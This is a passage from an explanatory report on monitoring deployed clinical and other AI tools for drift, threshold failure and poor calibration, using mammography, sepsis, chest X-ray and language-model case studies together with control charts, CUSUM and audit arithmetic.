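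The staggered dates make the upgrade a convincing explanation, since a change in who came for screening would have affected all the machines at once. The first human reader's monthly recall rate also stayed low, at 3.8 to 6.9 per cent before the upgrade and 2.5 to 7.9 per cent after it. Where people and a tool read the same cases, comparing their rates is an easy way to tell a change in the tool's behaviour from a change in the patients.

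Kheiron then calculated a threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The table gives the results for 45,444 screens that were not used to set the thresholds.

| Reader | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold set in advance | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

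Resetting the threshold removed about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 cancers that the original threshold would have flagged. Correcting the jump, unlike noticing it, required labels. So few women with confirmed cancer had attended since the upgrade that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra cancer cases.

All of this happened on old images, so it caused no unnecessary recalls. According to the University of Glasgow, the local tuning restored Mia's expected performance and made possible a prospective study in which the tool helped find 11 more cancers, an increase of 10.4 per cent.

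A deployer usually knows the date of an upgrade and can plan a check around it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) advises hospitals to check a model's outputs whenever a new device starts supplying its data. It also advises them to have the IT department report any change upstream of a model to the committee that oversees the model.

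### Why the ranking can hold while the threshold fails

Mia's AUROC over the whole dataset was 0.95, so a team looking only at this figure would have thought the tool was working well. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three healthy women score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, two women with cancer score 0.50 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.30. If an upgrade adds 0.15 to every score, the women with cancer still score highest, so the AUROC stays at a perfect 1. But two of the healthy women now score 0.35 and 0.40, so the tool recalls them.

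AUROC is even less informative about systems that must keep false alarms very rare. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a malware detector on three months of files from a public collection and tested it on files from the next eleven months. The AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold, which was meant to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files, flagged 0.35 per cent in one month and 0.62 per cent in another. At the higher rate, a company that checks 100,000 harmless files a day would receive 620 false alarms a day instead of the 100 it had planned for.

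The AUROC hardly moved because the rise in the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.62 per cent involved only an extra 0.52 per cent of harmless files. Even if all of them had jumped from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUROC would have fallen by only 0.0052. Canale therefore recommends monitoring the alert rate at the threshold instead of the AUROC. This works without labels where nearly all files are harmless, because the alert rate is then close to the false alarm rate.

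Overseers can also use the alert rate to correct a threshold before any outcomes are known. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography tool at 12 sites in London without letting it influence anyone's care. They had chosen the thresholds using images from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. They aimed to keep the tool's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. After about two weeks, they compared the rates and reset the thresholds.

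| Screening service | Tool, before reset | Human, before reset | Tool, after reset | Human, after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The reset brought the first service to its target but left the second well above it. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer mammography machines and human readers who had become more selective. In their older data, the tool recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on the newer Hologic machine and 6.3 per cent of those on its predecessor.

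Resetting a threshold until the alert rate looks normal is risky. If more of the women really have cancer, a good tool should recall more of them, and forcing the rate back down would make it miss some of those cancers. Kelly and colleagues tied the target to the human reader's rate, which gives some protection because that rate should rise too.

### Control charts

The jumps in Scotland were obvious on a graph. For smaller changes, an overseer needs to know how much an alert rate varies by chance. A control chart plots the rate for each week or month between two limits, and a point outside them is a signal to investigate. With p for the normal alert rate and n for the number of cases in the period, the usual three-sigma limits are

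p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error of the rate, written as sigma. At a normal rate of 5 per cent and 2,000 cases a week, sigma is 0.49 percentage points, so the limits are about 3.5 and 6.5 per cent. With 200 cases a week, the limits are 0.4 and 9.6 per cent. If nothing has changed, roughly one week in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance.

A small site has wide limits, so it takes longer to detect a change. If the true alert rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, the site with 2,000 cases a week will get a signal after about five weeks on average, and the site with 200 after about a year. The smaller site could narrow its limits by plotting monthly rates instead, but then nobody would look at the figures for a month.

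A chart would have caught the change after the Scottish upgrade. The lowest monthly recall rate after the upgrade was 23.8 per cent, in a month with 332 screens. If Mia's normal recall rate is taken as 11 per cent, the upper limit for a month of that size is about 16 per cent. The highest and lowest rates from before the upgrade both fall within the limits for their months. A separate chart for each machine would also have shown which machines to check.

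The formula assumes that cases are independent and that the normal rate is constant, but real rates vary with the season, the day of the week and the mix of patients. Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week differences in London in both the human readers' figures and the tool's. A team can allow for this by first plotting several months of accepted performance, then widening the limits if too many ordinary weeks fall outside them.

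### CUSUM for slow changes

A control chart judges each week separately, so it is slow to detect a rate that has crept up a little and stayed there. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one week to the next. For each week t with alert rate xₜ, it updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − p − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the chart signals when the total exceeds a limit h. The total can't go below zero, so a run of low weeks does not offset a later rise. A second total tracks falls in the same way. Common choices are half a standard error for k and five standard errors for h. For the site with 2,000 cases a week, these are about 0.25 and 2.4 percentage points, so each week the chart adds the alert rate minus 5.25 per cent to the total. The rates below are invented.

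| Week | Alert rate | Rate minus 5.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5.2% | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 5.8% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.5% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 5.7% | 0.45 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 5.6% | 0.35 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 5.7% | 0.45 | 2.50 |

No single week comes near the control chart's upper limit of 6.5 per cent, but the CUSUM gives a signal in week 8. A CUSUM with these settings takes about 10 weeks on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard error, from 5 to about 5.5 per cent, while a three-sigma chart takes about 44. The CUSUM gives no more false alarms than the chart.

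A lower h would detect the change sooner but raise more false alarms. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to a model's measured performance. Measuring performance requires labels, but the arithmetic is the same for an alert rate. A related tool, AIM-CU, which Prathapan presented for the US Food and Drug Administration, lets the user start from an acceptable rate of false alarms, then calculates the settings and estimates how long a change of a given size would go undetected.

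### Comparing whole sets of scores

An alert rate depends only on whether each score is above or below the threshold. Most of the scores could double without any of them crossing it, and the alert rate would stay the same. The population stability index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which the previous section applied to input data, can also detect such a shift in the scores. But both are applied to one variable at a time, so when a model returns many scores for each case, they can miss a change in how the scores vary together.

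Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, describe a method from American Express for comparing many variables at once in very large datasets. They tested it on input features, but it would also accept a list of scores. The method splits the training data, the reference data and the new data into the same number of batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a batch of new data. A paired t-test then checks whether the two sets of distances differ on average. The method needs the distances to the reference data because some measures give a positive distance even between two samples from the same population.

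Using batches saves a lot of computation. If the computation a measure needs grows with the square of the sample size, 50 comparisons of 100 cases take a fiftieth as much as one comparison of 5,000. The usual alternative, a permutation test like the one in the Ontario X-ray study, also repeats the large comparison many times.

Tan and colleagues simulated data with 100 features and gave each method roughly the same amount of computation. With no drift, the methods raised false alarms in 3 to 6 per cent of runs, close to the intended 5 per cent. The table shows how often three of the methods missed a small change. Two of the three are batched versions of distance measures. One uses maximum mean discrepancy, which the Ontario X-ray monitors also used, and the other uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each value is under the two distributions.

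| Simulated change | Kolmogorov-Smirnov on each feature | Batched maximum mean discrepancy | Batched Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every average rises by 0.03 standard deviations | 0% missed | 25% missed | 98% missed |
| Every variance rises by 1% | 95% missed | 96% missed | 16% missed |
| Correlation between features rises from 0 to 0.06 | 93% missed | 40% missed | 0% missed |

No method was best at detecting every kind of change. Testing each feature separately worked very well for shifts in the averages, partly because the test needs so little computation that it could use 87,900 new cases within the computing budget, compared with 10,000 for the two batched measures. It could not detect the change in correlation because each feature on its own looked the same as before.

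Tan and colleagues then used past comparisons with known answers to train a small neural network that combines the results of four tests. It was correct in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best single test. However, the network was tested on the same kinds of change it had been trained on, and every experiment used artificial data with an abrupt shift. Although Tan and colleagues call the method statistical process control, it tests each new set of data separately instead of accumulating evidence as CUSUM does. The method is promising for a company with a lot of data and many variables, but a control chart is simpler and probably good enough for a tool with one score and one threshold.

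### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US provider of electronic health records, sells a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

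| Weeks from first case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| +1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| +5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day three weeks before the first case to 57 three weeks after it. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, but results were more mixed at smaller ones.

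The share of patients with alerts rose faster than the number of alerts because hospitals cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients home. If the same 953 patients had triggered alerts and only patients without alerts had stayed away, the share would have risen from 9 to 14 per cent with no change in the model's behaviour. Falling patient numbers can account for a little under half of the rise. In the first week after the first case, the share rose while the number of alerts fell slightly. An overseer should plot both figures, because the number of alerts determines nurses' workload and a control chart uses the share.

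The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. A chart might have given an earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, the combined alert rate averaged 9.0 per cent. On a chart with that as the normal rate, the 24 hospitals together cross the upper limit in week +1. A single hospital of average size, with wider limits, would probably have crossed it in week +2. (Patients who stay for several days can raise several alerts, so the true limits are somewhat wider than the formula gives.)

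Researchers interpret the extra alerts differently. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that decided to pause the alerts, call them spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift in addition to the change in patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they note that many of the remaining patients were seriously ill. They add that even accurate alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. The alert rate doesn't show whether the extra alerts were spurious, but the committee didn't need to know that before pausing them.

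### The model before and after the pandemic

The sepsis model had serious problems before COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. About one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says the results differed from Epic's because Epic had used billing codes to label sepsis cases.

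In the two months before the pandemic reached the 24 hospitals, the combined alert rate stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 per cent, so a control chart would have shown nothing wrong. A control chart can only show whether a system is behaving as it did in the reference period, so someone has to use labelled data to establish that performance in that period was acceptable.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the original model's at every site. But staff would still have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours.

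To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the revised model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Based on the published accuracy figures, at this level of detection it would raise an alert for about 19 per cent of visits at Michigan, compared with about 5 per cent at MetroHealth in Cleveland. A hospital therefore can't copy its threshold or its normal alert rate from another hospital, even one that uses the same product.

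A model's measured performance also depends on whether a team counts patients or individual scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the revised model had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5 per cent with the first method and 4 per cent with the second. Alert rates per patient and per score will differ just as widely, so a team has to use the same one when it compares periods.

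### What an alert rate can miss

False alarms and missed cases can cancel out in the total number of alerts. The invented hospital in the first section had 135 alerts a month, 90 for real bleeds and 45 false. If the tool caught only 70 of the bleeds and raised 65 false alarms, the total would still be 135. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a similar pattern in 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. The original model raised an alert in 4.9 per cent of visits, and 3.7 per cent involved sepsis, so the alert rate looked reasonable. Yet 4,930 of the visits with an alert did not involve sepsis, and 3,180 visits with sepsis had no alert.

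When the condition is rare, the alert rate mostly measures false alarms. With the corrected thresholds, Mia flagged 5,896 of the 45,444 Scottish screens, and only 277 were cancers found at screening. If it had missed all 277 and nothing else had changed, its recall rate would have fallen from 13.0 to 12.4 per cent. On a monthly control chart with 1,000 screens a month, the limits are about three percentage points either side of the normal rate, so the drop would almost certainly have stayed within them. To find such a failure, overseers need to know which of the women the tool did not flag had cancer.

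## Sending low-confidence cases to people: breast screening in Germany

At the inference stage, an overseer can also use the model's confidence in each case. The deployer lets the system decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person, which is called deferral or abstention. Reviewers then spend their time on the hard cases. The danger is that nobody rechecks a case the model got wrong with high confidence, such as a cancer it scored as clearly normal.

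### Calibration and coverage

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence s, the share of correct predictions equals s:

P(correct | confidence = s) = s

Nine in ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9 should therefore be right. To measure how far a model falls short, analysts usually sort its predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). With n_b for the number of cases in bin b and n for the total, the formula is

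ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

An invented model handles 1,000 cases a month, in three bins.

| Bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Errors if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 400 | 99% | 4 |
| High confidence | 400 | 95% | 20 |
| Low confidence | 200 | 70% | 60 |

If the errors match the last column, the ECE is zero. If the middle bin has 60 errors instead of 20, its accuracy is 85 per cent, ten percentage points below its confidence, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.04. The ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Kivimäki and colleagues use 20 bins with equal numbers of cases, because equal-sized bins make the result less sensitive to the number of bins.

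A deployer who wants to defer cases has to choose a confidence threshold. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice in terms of coverage, the share of all cases that the model decides, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. If the invented model is calibrated, deciding every case gives it a coverage of 100 per cent and a selective risk of 8.4 per cent. Deferring the low-confidence bin lowers coverage to 80 per cent and risk to 3 per cent. Deciding only the top bin lowers them to 40 per cent and 1 per cent.

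Good calibration does not guarantee a useful threshold. A model that attached a confidence of 91.6 per cent to all 1,000 cases, and got 916 of them right, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which cases to send to a person. For deferral to work, correct predictions also have to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Three routes through the German programme

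*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests.

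The AI tool, Vara MG, gives each examination a score between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious). It makes a suggestion only near the two ends of the scale, using separately tuned models for each end.

| Route | What a radiologist using Vara's viewer gets | Share of examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Confident normal | A "normal" tag in the worklist | 56.7% |
| No confident prediction | No suggestion | 41.7% |
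| Confident suspicion | A warning and a marked region, if the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious | 1.5% |

The thresholds were set using separate, older data, with targets of about 60 per cent normal tags and 1.5 per cent warnings, and the actual shares were close to these. The warning, which Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net, appears only after the radiologist's first judgement. This is meant to limit over-reliance on the AI.

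Two radiologists still read every examination in this study, including those the tool tagged as normal. They could use Vara's viewer or their usual software, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of them used Vara's viewer. The analysis covers 461,818 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

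The safety net triggered in 3,959 examinations in the AI group. In 2,233 of them, the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious and so got the warning. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in the group. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the tool had tagged as normal.

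Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a programme in which nobody reads the normal-tagged examinations. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group and the recall rate 15.0 per cent lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7 per cent fewer examinations to read. The simulation counts the 20 cancers as missed. It cannot count any cancers that both the tool and the radiologists overlooked, because the study followed some women for only 200 days after screening.

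### What the missing randomisation does to the results

The radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination and could see the normal tag in the worklist before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had a better zoom and made it easier to share annotations at the consensus conference. Suspicious cases therefore tended to end up in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

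The analysis corrected for this by estimating, for each examination, the probability that the radiologists would use Vara's viewer, given who they were and whether the tool had tagged the examination as normal. It then gave most weight to examinations where that probability was close to even. The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the AI group's detection rate was only about 8 per cent higher, and its recall rate was also higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

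The correction is reasonable, and the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other factors. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, gave a difference of 0.8 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so some bias could remain. Some of the extra cancers detected were also early and non-invasive, and some of those might never have caused harm. The rate of non-invasive cancers was 1.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group.

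A Swedish trial avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The AI sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include some that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is better evidence that routing by risk can be safe, though a person still read every mammogram.

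### Learning when to defer

Vara's thresholds depend only on the tool's score. A system called CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, also takes into account how well clinicians do on similar cases. In the earlier preprint, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, explain how it learns to defer without any change to the diagnostic model:

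1. The developers collect past cases with three pieces of information: the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome.
2. They estimate how the scores are distributed for each combination of outcome and clinical decision, smoothing the results because there are few positive cases.
3. For each score, they calculate whether the clinicians or the model would do better, given how much weight they put on missed disease and false alarms.
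4. CoDoC defers the cases with scores at which the clinicians have the advantage.

It can therefore defer a case that the model is fairly sure about if clinicians are usually right about such cases and the model is not. The smoothing in step 2 matters because several thresholds may fit a small set of past cases equally well, and some of them will fail on new cases.

For the British test, the developers fitted CoDoC on 12,169 screening cases, 243 of them cancers, and tested it on 25,856 other women. Compared with standard double reading, it produced 25 per cent fewer false positives at the same level of cancer detection and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent for three of five commercial models. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral strategy based on the models' scores could have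 significantly improved the results.

These results come from past decisions by clinicians reading a normal mix of cases, and clinicians might read differently if they saw only the deferred ones. CoDoC also needs new labelled cases whenever the model, the scanners or the clinicians change, since any of these changes could alter the scores at which it is better to defer to clinicians.

### Errors that never reach the queue

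The invented model decides 800 of its 1,000 cases at a mean confidence of 97 per cent, so its deployer expects 24 errors among them. If accuracy on these cases fell to 92 per cent while the confidence scores stayed the same, there would be 64 errors. The review queue would still contain 200 cases, the average confidence would not change, and reviewers would see none of the 40 extra errors.

In a trial, people may also be checking the cases that the AI clears. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* on a trial in which the AI strategy excluded about two-thirds of mammograms from human reading. Detection rose by 15 per cent and recall by nearly as much. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, the same 31,301 women's mammograms also went through standard double reading in parallel, so radiologists could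 still find cancers in mammograms that the AI had cleared. A clinic that used only the AI strategy would lose this check.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the confident cases. If the deployer of the invented model checks 100 of the 800 each month, it should find about three errors when accuracy is 97 per cent and about eight when it is 92 per cent. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors, it would catch the decline in about 70 per cent of the months when accuracy is down to 92 per cent, and would have a false alarm in about 3 per cent of the months when accuracy is still 97 per cent.

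For rarer errors, auditors can use a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So an auditor who checks 300 random cases and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an audit for the UK. Under its plan, an AI tool would report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules on medical radiation currently prohibit. Hospitals would then lose their usual discrepancy audits, which rely on radiologists' reports, so the paper suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the tool called normal. Waiting for staff to report harm would probably not be enough, because they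 report few incidents involving medical devices. Regularly reading normal X-rays could also help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like.

An audit has to suit how rare the disease is. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of tools that sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The percentages below come from the counts it gives for four of these studies.

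| Setting | Sorted as normal | Abnormal X-rays among those | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 130 of 1,529 | 10 (7.7%) | 0.9% |
| Dutch hospitals | 885 of 1,670 | 18 (2.0%) | 8.0% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 936,252 of 1,309,443 | 749 (0.08%) | 3.8% |
| Several sites in India | 1,010,825 of 1,012,851 | 1,011 (0.10%) | 33% |

The Indian tool missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of its normal results was wrong. An audit of 300 normal results would find no errors about three times out of four. The Danish tool missed far fewer abnormal X-rays, but it would look much worse than the Indian tool in the same audit because most patients in the Danish study had abnormal X-rays. An auditor therefore needs to estimate both the share of abnormal X-rays a tool misses and the share of its normal results that are wrong. Vasilev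 and colleagues conclude that these tools are ready for clinical use, although only two of the 11 studies were prospective and they rate five as having a high risk of bias.

Breast screening is even harder to audit. Radiologists found 20 cancers among PRAIM's normal-tagged examinations, or about one in 7,700. If an auditor checked 300 of these examinations and found no cancer, that would show only that the rate is probably below 1 per cent. A tool that tagged every woman as normal would also have a rate below 1 per cent, since only 0.6 per cent of the women in the study had a cancer detected. To show that the rate is below one in 7,700, an auditor would need about 23,000 examinations with no cancer. At the study's average reading time of 39 seconds for normal-tagged examinations, that would take one radiologist about 250 hours.

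A second reading isn't a perfect label either. In the retrospective part of their London research, Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and found that the first human reader's sensitivity was only 43.7 per cent. Some of the missed cancers were probably not yet visible. A screening programme should therefore combine its audit with later diagnoses, including interval cancers. It could also audit extra cases from just below the normal threshold, where errors are likely to be more common, as long as it keeps a random sample for estimating the overall error rate.

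### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Audits take time, so some teams use the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy before labels arrive. The simplest method is to average the confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated and average 97 per cent, about 97 per cent of the predictions should be right. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased when the scores are calibrated.

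Confidence-based performance estimation extends the idea to false alarms and missed cases. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas. Suppose four patients have calibrated disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model flags the first two. The model can then be expected to make 0.9 + 0.8, or 1.7, correct flags and 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3, false alarms. It can be expected to miss 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4, cases among the other two patients. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 1.7 / (1.7 + 0.4), or 81 per cent.

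Average thresholded confidence, a method from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), estimates a model's error rate from the share of cases below a confidence threshold instead of from the average confidence. If the model was wrong on 8 per cent of the labelled reference cases, the analyst sets the threshold so that 8 per cent of those cases fall below it. If 13 per cent of the new cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 13 per cent. The model may be right on some cases below the threshold, since only the totals have to match. In tests on image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found this method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. Kivimäki and colleagues, using simulated data, found that the simple average often did better when the scores were close to calibrated.

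In screening, a single threshold for all cases mainly reflects the healthy majority. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that using a separate threshold for each class cut the average error in estimating sensitivity and precision from 17.1 to 8.5 points on one image dataset with artificial changes.

Both methods fail under concept drift, because drift alone doesn't change the scores or the estimate based on them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model may stay confident in predictions that have become incorrect. For the invented model, the estimate would stay at 97 per cent while the true accuracy was 92 per cent. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal the discrepancy. For the 800 accepted cases, the method that Kivimäki and colleagues derive gives a range of roughly 15 to 33 errors, far below the true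 figure of 64, because the range allows for chance but not for broken calibration.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem without assumptions about what has changed. Newer methods still depend on such assumptions. The method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. It gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones, then recalibrates the scores. Kivimäki's slides, *Estimating Model Performance* (2025), report that it gave the best estimates in tests on more than 900 combinations of census data and models, but they don't guarantee its accuracy under concept drift or for inputs unlike any in the reference data.

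A random audit supplies the labels needed to check whether the model is still calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart for this check that needs only the model's probabilities and the outcomes. Repeating an ordinary significance test every day works poorly because the false alarms add up. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a monitor that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long it runs.

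### Confidence from language models

A language model can write a fluent answer without giving any score, so an overseer has to get its confidence in another way. There are three common methods:

- **Token probabilities.** The model generates text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" can serve as the confidence. In a longer answer, the probabilities also depend on the choice of words, and some providers don't reveal them.
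- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model to give a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. This works with any chat system.
- **Agreement between samples.** The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies. If eight of ten answers agree, the confidence is 80 per cent. This costs ten times as much, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a perfect score.

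Earlier research cited by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities, though it is often still too high. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested stated confidence on eight open-weight models that read both images and text. Each model classified 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans by whether they showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and stated its confidence in each answer. Of these slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for a brain tumour and the rest from healthy volunteers. The table compares four of the models, with accuracy figures calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

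| Model | Mean stated confidence | Correct on the patients' slices |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 95% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95–96% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 92–94% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67–70% | 33% |

The models were badly overconfident, and their confidence scores were of little use for choosing which cases to defer. On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate to 5 per cent or less on the cases it would decide, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the outcomes. With an error limit of 10 per cent, Gemma-4-12B could decide 24.4 per cent of the slices, and no other model could decide more than 2.5 per cent. Recalibrating the scores would not help, because it would lower them without changing the order of the cases.

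Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended mainly on which answer it gave. Across patients and healthy volunteers, confidence averaged 96.9 per cent when the model correctly reported a tumour and 97.0 per cent when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no tumour, confidence averaged 90.5 per cent whether it was right or wrong. Among the patients, its "tumour" answers were right more often than its "no tumour" answers, so higher confidence went with being correct. Among the healthy volunteers, every "tumour" answer was wrong, so higher confidence went with being wrong.

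Testing on the wrong people can therefore mislead a deployer. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5 per cent limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring any slices, because it rarely reported a tumour in them. On the patients' slices, it missed more than half of the abnormalities. These are fairly small models working from single slices, so larger ones may do better. But a deployer would still need to test the threshold on labelled cases from the population it serves, with enough sick patients to reveal the abnormalities that the model misses with high confidence.

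## Finding groups for whom the system performs worse: Amsterdam's welfare checks

One of the brain-scan models in the previous section made few mistakes on healthy volunteers but missed more than half of the abnormalities in patients. A model can also do worse for one age group, nationality or hospital site than for another. An overseer counts these errors at the inference stage, but they are often caused during preprocessing by the choice of people and labels for the training data.

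Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 benefit applications and decides which to send to an investigator.

| Group | Applications | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 36 | 96% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 24 | 76% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 94% |

The tool is right 94 per cent of the time overall, but it gets almost a quarter of the smaller group's applications wrong. Accuracy can also be high even when a tool fails on a rare class of case. If only 70 of the 1,000 applications need investigating, a tool that never flags any is 93 per cent accurate and misses all 70.

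### Why the measures conflict

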